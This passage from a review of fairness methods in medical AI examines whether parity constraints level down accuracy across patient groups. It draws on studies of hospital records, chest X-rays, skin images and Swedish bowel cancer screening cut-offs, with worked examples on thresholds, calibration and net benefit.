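Few of these methods helped. For readmission, no method improved on ordinary training. For death in intensive care, ordinary training was best overall and for every group, including the worst-served. The clearest gain was in predicting deaths at Stanford, where balancing the data cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003. Picking models by the AUROC of the worst-served group did not raise that group's AUROC, but it raised AUROC by 0.007 for women, who were already better served than men, and by 0.013 for patients of "other" race or ethnicity, who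 were also among the better served. Robust optimisation across age groups lowered AUROC, particularly for younger patients.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. The table compares the two Stanford models by race and ethnicity. The readmission figures come from the earlier experiment by Pfohl and colleagues, which used slightly fewer patients.

| Group | AUROC, readmission | AUROC, death in hospital |
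|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Black | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| White | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Which group fares worst depends on the outcome and the measure. Black patients have the lowest AUROC for readmission, but white patients have the lowest for death. With few exceptions, the loss was higher in groups where more patients died. Among patients aged 18 to 29, 0.7% died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89, yet the model's AUROC was 0.73 for both groups. A method that helps the group with the highest loss will therefore tend to concentrate on the oldest patients, although the model ranks risk just as badly among young adults.

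Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better results for a particular group may need to collect more data on it, or more informative data. They add that their large datasets may have masked benefits that these methods would have in smaller ones. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that more data does not always help either. They added patients from other hospitals to the training data, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston records. This sometimes improved results for a group and sometimes worsened them, because patients and practices differ between hospitals. Many intuitive ways of choosing which data to add were unreliable. Combining extra data with recalibration, which adjusts the finished model's scores to match observed outcomes, was important for improving results for groups.

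### Moving a fair model to a new hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result with chest X-rays, but also a problem with it. The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with several settings for each. When ordinary models were used to detect an enlarged heart, the share of cases they missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar, including robust optimisation and a method that trains the model to stop a second network from guessing patients' age, sex or race.

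This seems to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later study. One reason may be that the earlier study forced both sensitivity and specificity to match across groups, while the later one focused on whichever error was more likely to delay treatment. A model can close a gap in missed cases by raising one group's scores or lowering another's, without changing AUROC within either group. The main comparison plots the gap against AUROC, so it does not show whether the worst-served patients had fewer missed cases or the others had more.

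On the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, meaning the reliability of their risk estimates varied more across groups. For age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85. These models also had lower F1 scores, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less well. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation.

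In one case, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women in how often it labelled ill patients healthy. In Boston, that error rate rose for both groups, by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Developers usually cannot test a model on the patients of every hospital that will use it, so the researchers looked for a measure in the development data that would predict fairness at other hospitals. On average, models whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in the development data. A hospital that accepts a less accurate model to close a gap therefore has no guarantee of parity among its own patients.

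### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* tuned every method on every dataset, so the criticism that early studies did not tune the penalised models properly does not apply to it. On its two skin-image datasets, the models had to identify malignant conditions. The benchmark compares younger and older patients on HAM10000, and lighter and darker skin on Fitzpatrick17k. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs for the better-served and worse-served groups. The better-served group's figure is the worse-served group's AUROC plus the published gap.

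| Method | HAM10000, better / worse served | Fitzpatrick17k, better / worse served |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.888 / 0.847 | 0.913 / 0.884 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0.856 / 0.826 | 0.904 / 0.885 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.890 / 0.840 | 0.920 / 0.901 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.883 / 0.848 | 0.926 / 0.890 |
| Bias mimicking | 0.895 / 0.865 | 0.923 / 0.899 |
| Random image changes | 0.897 / 0.847 | 0.927 / 0.902 |

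On HAM10000, the penalty made both groups worse off, as the penalised system did in the screening example. On Fitzpatrick17k, it lowered the result for the better-served group and left the other almost unchanged, as the cap did. Robust optimisation, which aims to help the worse-served group, did so on Fitzpatrick17k. On HAM10000, that group lost a little and the other gained a little.

Bias mimicking, a way of sampling the training images, improved results for both groups on both datasets. This suggests that a gap on medical images can be narrowed by levelling up, but the differences were small, and the benchmark tested for significance across all seven datasets together, not on the skin images alone. Random changes to the training images helped both groups on Fitzpatrick17k, but on HAM10000 they helped only the better-served group, which widened the gap without making either group worse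 off.

Other recent studies of skin images and patient records have also found that fairness methods can reduce performance. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* ranked combinations of models and fairness methods for classifying skin lesions, using a score that rewards both accuracy and parity. On one dataset, the top-ranked combination had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) 5.58% below that of the same model without a fairness method, which had the highest balanced accuracy of any tested.

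Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied Americans who received medication for opioid addiction between 2015 and 2019. Their models overestimated how likely Black patients were to stop treatment early. Reweighting the data, constraining the training and adjusting thresholds reduced particular gaps, but often raised error rates for other groups or lowered overall performance.

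Fairness methods can also produce what *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) calls a zero-sum trade-off, rather than levelling down. The study examined eight methods on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), though not specifically medical data. All eight lowered the share of people selected, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate for the advantaged group, and raised all three for the disadvantaged group.

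This result need not conflict with those of Pfohl and colleagues, who also used tabular data. Raising a group's sensitivity and its false alarms together has much the same effect as lowering its threshold, which does not change AUROC. The disadvantaged group's sensitivity can therefore rise even while AUROC falls in both groups. This could still help hospital patients if missed cases are much worse than false alarms.

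### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models learn from huge, varied collections of images and text, which might help them treat groups more equally. In the same benchmark, a general model called CLIP, with no extra training on skin images, had a gap of 0.023 on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with 0.029 for the ordinary model. But CLIP's overall AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary model. On HAM10000 its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

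*FairLLaVA* (2026) found the same on chest X-rays. Several general and medical vision-language models had small gaps between groups but performed substantially worse overall than the best models. A hospital that chose a model by its gap alone could get one that worked badly for everyone, even without a parity constraint. *FairLLaVA* also describes a training method that substantially reduced the gaps while keeping overall performance close to that of the best model, on X-rays from both Boston and Spain.

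Other developers report similar gains. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model trained to hide demographic information from a second network, and reports that both fairness and diagnosis improved. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a few worked examples with each new image instead of retraining it. They chose examples that were relevant to the image and balanced across demographic groups. This consistently reduced gaps by gender, race and ethnicity on several medical datasets, and accuracy remained strong.

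These results are promising, but in each case the researchers tested a method they had designed themselves. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training, the approach behind *AdFair-CLIP*, was one of the methods that could reach parity only by harming every group. The two studies used different kinds of model, so both results may be right. Independent comparisons with well-tuned competing methods would be more convincing.

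The most detailed evidence of a gain for small groups comes from *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, which corrected models for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, such as Hispanic women, instead of one attribute at a time. On the Boston patient records, this cut calibration error within the groups by 22.3% and the share of missed cases by 11.3%. In a second set of patients, calibration error fell by 28.3% and missed cases by 6.3%. AUROC did not change in either set, but in the second, average precision, a measure of how many of the model's flags are correct, fell by 4.5%.

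Correcting for combinations of attributes also did significantly better than correcting for each attribute separately. The study measured errors within each group as well as the gap between groups, so these results are better evidence of levelling up than a narrower gap alone would be.

### How often studies publish results by group

Results for each group would reveal levelling down, but few studies report them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 83 reported performance by sex, age or ethnicity, and six of those did not give the number of patients in each group. Nine reported performance by race or ethnicity. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

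Without such results, a good average can conceal a very bad result for one group. Walston and colleagues show how bad with a simple formula:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

One widely tested product for chest X-rays had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. If every missed case was a woman, its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. If every missed case belonged to a group that made up 14% of patients, its sensitivity for that group could have been zero. These are extremes rather than estimates, but the published averages do not rule them out. Publishing results for each group would not always settle the matter, because many studies are too small. Of 21 datasets used to test AI for detecting tuberculosis, 14 may have had too few patients for a reliable comparison of men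 and women.

Academic fairness studies compare groups, but often reduce the comparison to one number. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) tests models trained on large general datasets that can be adapted to many tasks. It compares their performance across age, gender and race, and summarises equalized odds as the smaller of two ratios, one for sensitivity and one for false alarms. A model with sensitivities of 90% and 81% in two groups has a sensitivity ratio of 0.9, the same as a model with sensitivities of 50% and 45%.

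*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* classifies each method by its effect on fairness and on overall accuracy. It counts a method as a "good trade-off" if accuracy falls by less than a set amount, so a method that made every group slightly worse off could pass.

This partly explains why the published record looks so favourable. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, 85% of which reported that their methods reduced bias. All the studies measured success by comparing groups, so the figure does not show that 85% of the methods helped anyone.

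### Data that the studies share

All 35 studies in that review used old records, and none tested a method in real clinical care. In the wider field, *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that all 467 papers it reviewed used retrospective data and 66% used only public datasets. Old records show what doctors diagnosed and did, so a patient whose disease nobody detected counts as healthy. They also cannot show whether a doctor would have noticed a model's mistake or ignored a correct warning.

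The experiments are also limited by their heavy use of AUROC. It measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one or a few, so a drop of 0.02 might change treatment for many patients or for none. Pfohl and colleagues warn against treating a model's performance as a measure of its benefit to patients. The experiments are therefore better evidence that parity constraints make models less accurate than that they make patients sicker.

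The studies are also not fully independent, because seven of the experiments described above used records or X-rays from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and several also used data from Stanford. This casts little doubt on the finding that strong penalties lower performance within groups, which researchers have reproduced with both records and images and in both places. But the size of the losses and which groups have the worst results could differ in a country with different diseases, scanners and barriers to care. Of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only those from Boston and Stanford included patients' race, so their tests in Spain and Vietnam could check whether fairness by age and sex carried over, but not fairness by race.

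## Why parity lowers accuracy, and when the loss can be avoided

In most of the hospital experiments, stronger fairness penalties made models worse for every group, but some later methods narrowed gaps without that loss. Part of the damage probably comes from how developers enforce parity rather than from parity itself. A constraint can lower accuracy because the easiest way to satisfy it is to change the least certain decisions in both groups. It can also conflict with calibration when a disease is more common in one group, and in large neural networks it may not address the cause of the gap. The conflict with calibration is mathematically unavoidable, but developers can avoid much of the remaining loss.

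### The cheapest way to close a gap

In a hypothetical example, a model gives calibrated risk scores to two groups, each with 100 cancers. It flags everyone whose risk is at least 50%, the threshold that produces the fewest errors if missed cancers and false alarms count equally.

| Predicted risk | Group 1: people / cancers | Group 2: people / cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 / 75 | none |
| 65% | none | 100 / 65 |
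| 60% | 25 / 15 | none |
| 40% | none | 25 / 10 |
| 20% | none | 75 / 15 |
| 1% | 1,000 / 10 | 1,000 / 10 |

The model finds 90 cancers in group 1 and 65 in group 2, where more of the cancers are in people with middling scores.

Suppose the developer must equalise sensitivity with as few extra errors as possible. Removing the flag from a person with risk r adds r missed cancers on average and removes 1 − r false alarms, so it adds 2r − 1 errors. Flagging someone below the threshold adds 1 − 2r. Both figures are smallest when r is close to 50%, so the developer starts with the patients in each group whose diagnosis is least certain.

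Removing the flags from the 25 people in group 1 with a 60% risk adds 5 errors and lowers that group's sensitivity to 75%. Flagging the 25 people in group 2 with a 40% risk also adds 5 errors and raises that group's sensitivity to 75%. The two groups now have equal sensitivity, with 10 more errors in total. To close the gap by raising only group 2's sensitivity, the developer would also have to flag the 75 people with a 20% risk, which would bring the total to 50 added errors.

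| Rule | Sensitivity, group 1 / group 2 | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 50% risk | 90% / 65% | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Cheapest parity | 75% / 75% | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Raise group 2 to 75%, leave group 1 alone | 90% / 75% | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Raise group 2 to 90% | 90% / 90% | 20 | 145 | 165 |

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues about the most accurate way to reach parity with a well-calibrated classifier. It is to worsen results for the better-served group and improve them for the worse-served one, changing the least certain decisions first. So a developer who requires parity and then maximizes accuracy will level down, even without intending to.

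Group 1's loss is unnecessary, because the third rule gives group 2 the same 75%, finds 15 more cancers in group 1 and makes fewer errors in total. A parity constraint excludes that rule because a gap remains between the groups.

The fourth rule looks bad only because the table counts every error equally. It misses 30 fewer cancers than the parity rule with the fewest errors and causes 70 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed cancer is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. With that threshold, the model in this case would find 90 cancers in each group, so there would be no gap to close. With other data, some gap would usually remain at any threshold, and changing the decisions for the people closest to that threshold would then do the least harm.

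Developers can end up with different risk thresholds for different groups without setting them by hand. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) examined every possible decision rule and found that the ones with the best trade-off between the decision-maker's goals and a fairness measure always apply thresholds on estimated risk that differ between groups. In one of their examples, a method that built fairness into training produced such thresholds even though the model had no access to group membership.

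Under some fairness measures, the best rule flags people with a lower estimated probability of disease ahead of people with a higher one. Requiring the same share of flags to be correct in each group can have this effect. A hospital that had to lower this share in one group could do so by leaving that group's most obvious cancers unflagged. Such rules are "Pareto-optimal" only if equality itself counts as a benefit, and patients could do much better without them.

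Mittelstadt and colleagues also found levelling down when they ran sample code from popular fairness toolkits. They used the quick-start code for Fairlearn, a free toolkit for enforcing fairness constraints, with minor changes that included a more flexible model. The data came from Adult, a standard dataset used to predict which Americans have high incomes. They enforced demographic parity, equal sensitivity and equal specificity in turn. Each time, the worse-off group improved and the better-off group declined (men under the first two constraints, women under the third). A sample from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, gave the same result, and some of IBM's other samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

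These data were not medical, but the cause would be the same in a clinic. Worse, if a model cannot infer a person's group, it cannot shift its predictions for the two groups in opposite directions, and the constraint may then lower performance for both.

### When a disease is more common in one group

The result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, that a calibrated score cannot generally satisfy equalized odds, follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of a group that has the disease, s₁ the average score of its members who have it, and s₀ the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal p:

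p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p

Rearranging this gives:

s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p)

Equalized odds at every threshold requires s₁ and s₀ each to be the same in both groups. The left-hand side would then be the same too, but the right-hand side differs whenever the disease is more common in one group. The only exception is a perfect score, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.

Suppose that 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have a disease, and that people with the disease get an average score of 0.6 in both groups. Calibration then requires healthy people to have an average score of 0.1 in group 1 and about 0.044 in group 2. A developer who wants equalized odds could raise the healthy scores in group 2 to an average of 0.1. But the model would then predict 150 cases among every 1,000 people in group 2, when only 100 have the disease.

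This is one reason calibration got worse when Zhang and colleagues pushed chest X-ray models towards equalized odds. No training method can remove the conflict, but a better model makes it smaller. If the model gave patients with the disease an average predicted risk of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same adjustment would lead it to predict about 113 cases instead of 150.

A similar problem affects yes-or-no flags. Suppose a cancer test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, and 2% of the first group and 1% of the second have the cancer. Of every 10,000 people in the first group, the test flags 160 with cancer and 980 without it, so 14% of the flags are correct. In the second group, it flags 80 with cancer and 990 without it, so 7.5% are correct. A doctor who assumed a flag meant the same risk for every patient would misjudge the risk in at least one group.

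Hospitals therefore have to choose between equal sensitivity across groups and equal treatment for patients with the same risk. They can equalise sensitivity without distorting the risk scores by using a different threshold for each group, but then one patient may be referred while another with the same risk is sent home. Someone who thinks that equal risk should mean equal treatment will object to that, even if it finds more cancers in the worse-served group.

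### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks have a further problem. Zietlow and colleagues explain it by dividing a model's expected error on new data into parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is error that no model could avoid, because the same input can have different correct labels. Bias is systematic error that remains because the model is too simple to fit the data. Variance is the extra error that comes from having learned from one particular set of examples rather than another. (In the full version, noise and variance have multipliers that depend on how the developer measures error.) The gap between groups A and B is then:

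gap = |(noise A + bias A + variance A) − (noise B + bias B + variance B)|

In a simple model, noise and bias are much larger than variance, and developers can measure both on the training data. A constraint that balances errors between groups in that data will usually balance them for new people too. Researchers designed most fairness methods for this setting.

Large image classifiers are different. They can fit almost any set of training images without error, even if somebody assigns the labels at random, so bias is close to zero. Most image datasets also have only one label per image, so measured noise is zero. What remains is:

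gap ≈ |variance A − variance B|

Suppose a network labels every training image correctly but gets 6% of new images wrong in group 1 and 10% in group 2. Both groups have a training error of zero, so a penalty on the gap between their training errors is also zero and does nothing to reduce the errors on group 2's new images.

Yet published methods reduce the gap on new images. Zietlow and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds, so anything that makes a model worse tends to narrow the gap. A fairness penalty may add noise to training, and unsuitable artificial images or stopping training early can also harm the model.

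They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The methods included showing the network more images from smaller groups, penalising the gap, training against a second network that predicts a person's sex, and adding artificial images. They compared each method with the corresponding ordinary model and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the group that had done better lost more. All but one also lowered sensitivity, which many of them were meant to equalise.

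Among the medical results, this explanation fits those from image models best. Pfohl and colleagues also used neural networks, but they were predicting events such as death or readmission, which depend on a great deal that hospital records do not contain. With that much noise, a fairness penalty on the training data would have had an effect, so the losses there need another explanation. Zietlow and colleagues limit the argument to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, so it does not apply to demographic parity.

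### Setting a floor instead of closing the gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum rate constraints. In the invented case, a minimum sensitivity of 75% would lead the developer to the third rule, which raises group 2 to 75% and leaves group 1 at 90%. Lowering group 1's sensitivity would not help meet that minimum, so the developer would no longer have a reason to do it.

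An experiment on the Adult dataset demonstrated the idea by moving each group's threshold separately to produce many versions of the classifier, then discarding any version that another beat on both accuracy and fairness. Under demographic parity, the share of the better-off group selected kept falling as the constraint tightened. With a floor on selection rates, the share of the worse-off group selected rose until the two groups were equal, and then both rose together. When the floor and ordinary parity gave women the same selection rate, the floor left men's selection rate and accuracy unchanged. Results for specificity were similar but noisier.

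Raising the worse-off group's performance without lowering the other's usually reduces overall accuracy more for the same degree of equality, as with the fourth rule in the invented case. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this loss and say that a health service should pay for the extra follow-up. They report results on the training data because results on new data would have been harder to read, so their results show how the method works rather than how well it would perform in use. A model that flags everyone would meet any minimum set for sensitivity alone, so a hospital would also need to limit false alarms.

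### Different cut-offs for women and men

Bowel cancer screening is a real-world test of levelling up with thresholds, although it does not involve AI. People post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it in micrograms per gram (µg/g). Anyone whose result is above a cut-off is offered a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The screening works like a model with one score and one threshold.

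At the same cut-off, the fecal immunochemical test (FIT) misses a larger share of cancers in women than in men. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* reports that at 120 µg/g it finds 52.4% of cancers in women and 57.6% in men. *Sex and gender-oriented colorectal cancer screening* suggests several reasons: women have less haemoglobin in their blood, their slower bowels give the blood more time to break down, and men more often take drugs such as aspirin that cause bleeding.

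Since 2015, colorectal cancer screening in Sweden's Stockholm–Gotland region has used a cut-off of 40 µg/g for women and 80 µg/g for men. Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom (2022), in *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*, followed about 214,000 people aged 60 to 69 for two years after their invitation. They counted the cancers that screening found and those that doctors diagnosed after a negative test, and estimated what would have happened if the men's cut-off had also applied to women.

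| First round of screening | Women, 40 µg/g | Women, 80 µg/g (estimated) | Men, 80 µg/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 1,944 | 1,100 | 1,577 |
| Cancers found | 122 | 93 | 135 |
| Colonoscopies that found no cancer | 1,822 | 1,007 | 1,442 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 56% | 62% |
| Positive tests that led to a cancer diagnosis | 5.5% | 7.6% | 7.3% |

The lower cut-off found 29 more cancers in women, an increase of almost a third, and men were no worse off than with a cut-off of 80 for everyone. It also led to 844 more colonoscopies, of which 815 found no cancer, or about 28 for every extra cancer found. Some of those 815 will have found polyps, growths that doctors can remove before they become cancerous.

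The last two rows also show the conflict that arises when a disease is more common in one group. With the same cut-off for everyone, a positive result was nearly as likely to mean cancer in one sex as in the other, but the test found a smaller share of women's cancers. The lower cut-off for women raised that share but made a positive result less likely to mean cancer for them. Probably no pair of cut-offs would equalise both measures.

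In that first round the region overshot, making sensitivity significantly higher in women than in men. The 56% is an estimate that assumes every cancer in the women with readings between 40 and 79 would have been found within two years. If some had gone undetected for longer, the measured sensitivity at a cut-off of 80 would have been higher.

With more data, the results for women and men became similar. In *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program*, Ribbing Wilén and Blom (2023) found a sensitivity of 68% in women and 64% in men over two rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. A cut-off of 80 for both sexes would have made the test significantly less sensitive in women. Relative to how common the disease was before screening, cancers diagnosed between rounds were about equally frequent in both sexes.

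Whether Sweden levelled up depends on the alternative. Compared with a cut-off of 80 for everyone, women gained and men lost nothing. But the region could have offered the 844 extra colonoscopies to men with readings just below 80, who might have had more cancers than the women did. A service with a fixed number of colonoscopies can miss fewer cancers in one group only by missing more in the other, as the screening service does when it shifts effort to group 2. The Swedish studies give no estimate of how many cancers a lower cut-off would have found in men.

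In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), who work for the drug company GSK, use this programme as a model for AI. They reject raising the men's cut-off to match women's results, because it would only miss more cancers. They would adjust thresholds when testing has shown that a system underdiagnoses a group, the follow-up carries little risk, the benefit of finding the disease is large, and a person reviews the cases it flags. For example, if an AI system for mammograms underdiagnosed cancer in Black women, a lower threshold for them would cause more false alarms, but a human reader would review the images before anyone did a biopsy. They also say hospitals should keep checking their thresholds, because diseases and patients change.

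England, by contrast, had a cut-off of 120 µg/g for everyone until 2026, when the health service began lowering it to 80 µg/g, again for everyone. The change will reach the whole country by March 2028, so for now the cut-off depends on where a person lives. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) estimates that screening at the lower cut-off will find about 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of around 11%, and require 35% more screening colonoscopies. Scotland and Wales already use 80 µg/g, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026).

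This helps both sexes, so it Pareto-dominates the old cut-off if the service can staff it without taking staff from other patients. But it will probably not close the gap, since the Swedish estimate at 80 µg/g was still lower for women than for men. Separate cut-offs would narrow the gap, and fairness is not the only argument for them. *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing* cites a model of the Finnish population in which the best cut-offs, and the best ages to start and stop screening, differed by sex.

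### More data, real or artificial

Changing a model's decision threshold can only trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. To make fewer errors in total, the model has to get better at telling ill people from healthy ones.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the worst-served group. In large image models, variance accounts for nearly all the gap, and it generally falls as training data become more numerous and varied. The researchers suggest that developers repeatedly test the model on data it has not seen, find the group with the highest error, collect more examples from that group and train again. Under certain conditions, this process is guaranteed to make the highest group error as low as possible.

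More data will not help if the gap comes from noise, as when a tumour is invisible on one group's scans. Data from elsewhere can also be unsuitable, as Tan, Shen and colleagues found when they added patients from other hospitals. Abdulrahman and Trengove warn that collecting data can take years or even decades, so they want adjusted thresholds in the meantime.

When no more real data are available, developers can create artificial examples. Zietlow and colleagues' method uses an image generator that represents each photograph as a point in a mathematical space. The method takes a photograph and several similar ones with the same label, such as "wears glasses", picks a random point between them, and generates a new face with that label from that point. In the adaptive version, the developer checks after each training step which group has the lowest accuracy on separate test images and adds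 artificial images for that group.

The table shows two of the experiments. One compares men and women and uses 10,000 training images. The other uses 160,000 and compares four groups: men and women with and without the feature the model is meant to detect.

| Experiment | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, worst-served group | Gap in sensitivity between sexes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ordinary training | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 |
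| Two groups, adaptive images | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 |
| Four groups, ordinary training | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 |
| Four groups, adaptive images | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 |

With two groups, results improved slightly both overall and for the worst-served group, but the gap in sensitivity grew. A developer who judged methods by that gap would have rejected the one that helped. With four groups, the worst-served group gained more than six points, but overall accuracy fell.

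The method is less promising for medicine than these figures suggest. The gains with two groups are small, and simpler random changes to the images helped more. In a related test, the artificial images raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 89.15% to 89.63%, while a standard package of random changes raised it to 90.17%, and the two together reached 90.33%. In the main comparison, the artificial images also improved accuracy but reduced sensitivity, which usually matters more in screening. The method also assumes that every image generated between two pictures with the same label should have that label. This is plausible for glasses, but an image halfway between two scans with small tumours in different places might not show a convincing tumour.

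### Training that rules out needless losses

Another approach is to change the training so that it cannot produce a Pareto-dominated model. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, first show that penalties can waste accuracy even in simple models. They trained a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, on three samples of American employment data. As they increased the penalty, the model moved away from the best available combinations of results for men and women. Near-zero training error cannot explain this, so penalties can also waste accuracy for another reason.

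Their method, called BADR, works on two levels. On the lower level, it gives each group a weight and finds the model with the smallest weighted total:

weight 1 × loss in group 1 + weight 2 × loss in group 2

If both weights are positive, no other model can be better for one group and as good for the other, because that model would have a smaller total. The upper level adjusts the weights until this model has the best possible score on the developer's chosen fairness measure. An ordinary penalty lacks this protection because it adds a separate term that a model can reduce by doing worse in group 1.

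In the screening example, such a method would shift effort to group 2, because that is the undominated option with the smaller gap. It would never pick the cap or the penalised system.

Tanji and colleagues report that BADR improved the chosen fairness measure compared with minimax training and balanced data, without lowering accuracy on test data. But its guarantee covers only losses on the training data. In a large image network, those losses are close to zero for every group whatever the weights, so the guarantee gives little assurance about new patients. The accompanying software is built for tabular data and simpler models, so it suits hospital records better than scans. BADR also closes the gap as far as the undominated models allow, however much group 1 loses for a small gain in group 2. Someone with a prioritarian weight close to 1 might prefer to stop earlier.

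### Leaving uncertain cases to a doctor

A model can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the patient to a doctor. In the invented case, suppose it abstains for everyone whose risk is between 20% and 60%. That is 25 people in group 1, of whom 15 have cancer, and 100 people in group 2, of whom 25 have cancer. If doctors find 80% of these cancers in each group, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 87% in group 1 and rises from 65% to 85% in group 2. Group 1 loses a little because the model had been flagging all 25 of its patients in this range, and so had caught all 15 cancers.

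Abstaining therefore helps most where the model would otherwise have sent people home. A developer could avoid the loss in group 1 by letting the model abstain only below the threshold and still flag people above it. Either way, doctors would examine many more people from group 2, who might wait longer for a result. The benefit also depends on doctors being good at the cases that are hard for the model. In the screening example, doctors working alone also did worse for group 2, so passing patients to them could bring back some of the gap.

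## Whether lower accuracy means worse care

Egalitarians, prioritarians and defenders of the Pareto principle all compare how well off patients are, but most of the experiments measured how well models predict. Pfohl and colleagues, for example, judged their models of hospital records by AUROC, average precision and loss. To find out whether patients are worse off, researchers need a measure that accounts for the threshold at which doctors act.

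### Net benefit

Net benefit is a measure of the decisions that a model leads to. It counts true positives (people with the disease whom the model flags) and subtracts false positives (people without it whom the model flags), after weighting each false positive by the odds of the threshold t. For n patients:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit weights false alarms by the trade-off implied by the threshold. At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts a ninth as much as a case found, and at 20% it counts a quarter as much. In the screening example, the number of false alarms is the same under every option, so net benefit ranks the options by the number of cancers found.

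In another invented example, a model sorts 1,000 patients into three risk bands. The high band has 100 people, 50 of whom have the disease. The middle band has 300 people and 45 cases, and the low band has 600 people and 5 cases. Two fairer models each sort the same patients into only two bands. Model A combines the middle and low bands and gives everyone in them a risk of about 6%. Model B combines the high and middle bands and gives everyone in them a risk of about 24%.

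| Model | AUROC | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, 20% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000 patients, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 37.5 | 61.1 |
| Model A | 0.72 | 37.5 | 44.4 |
| Model B | 0.81 | 18.8 | 61.1 |

Whether a loss of AUROC matters to patients depends on the treatment threshold. If doctors treat at 20%, model A has a much lower AUROC than the original but flags the same 100 people, so no patient's treatment changes. Model B's AUROC falls by less than half as much, but it flags all 400 people in the top two bands. It finds 45 more cases than the original but raises 255 more false alarms, and net benefit halves. At a 10% threshold, the two models' positions are reversed.

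Developers usually fit a model to outcomes in general and choose a threshold later. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) propose training for net benefit at the relevant threshold instead. Net benefit jumps each time a patient's prediction crosses the threshold, which standard training methods cannot handle, so Gorgels and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve.

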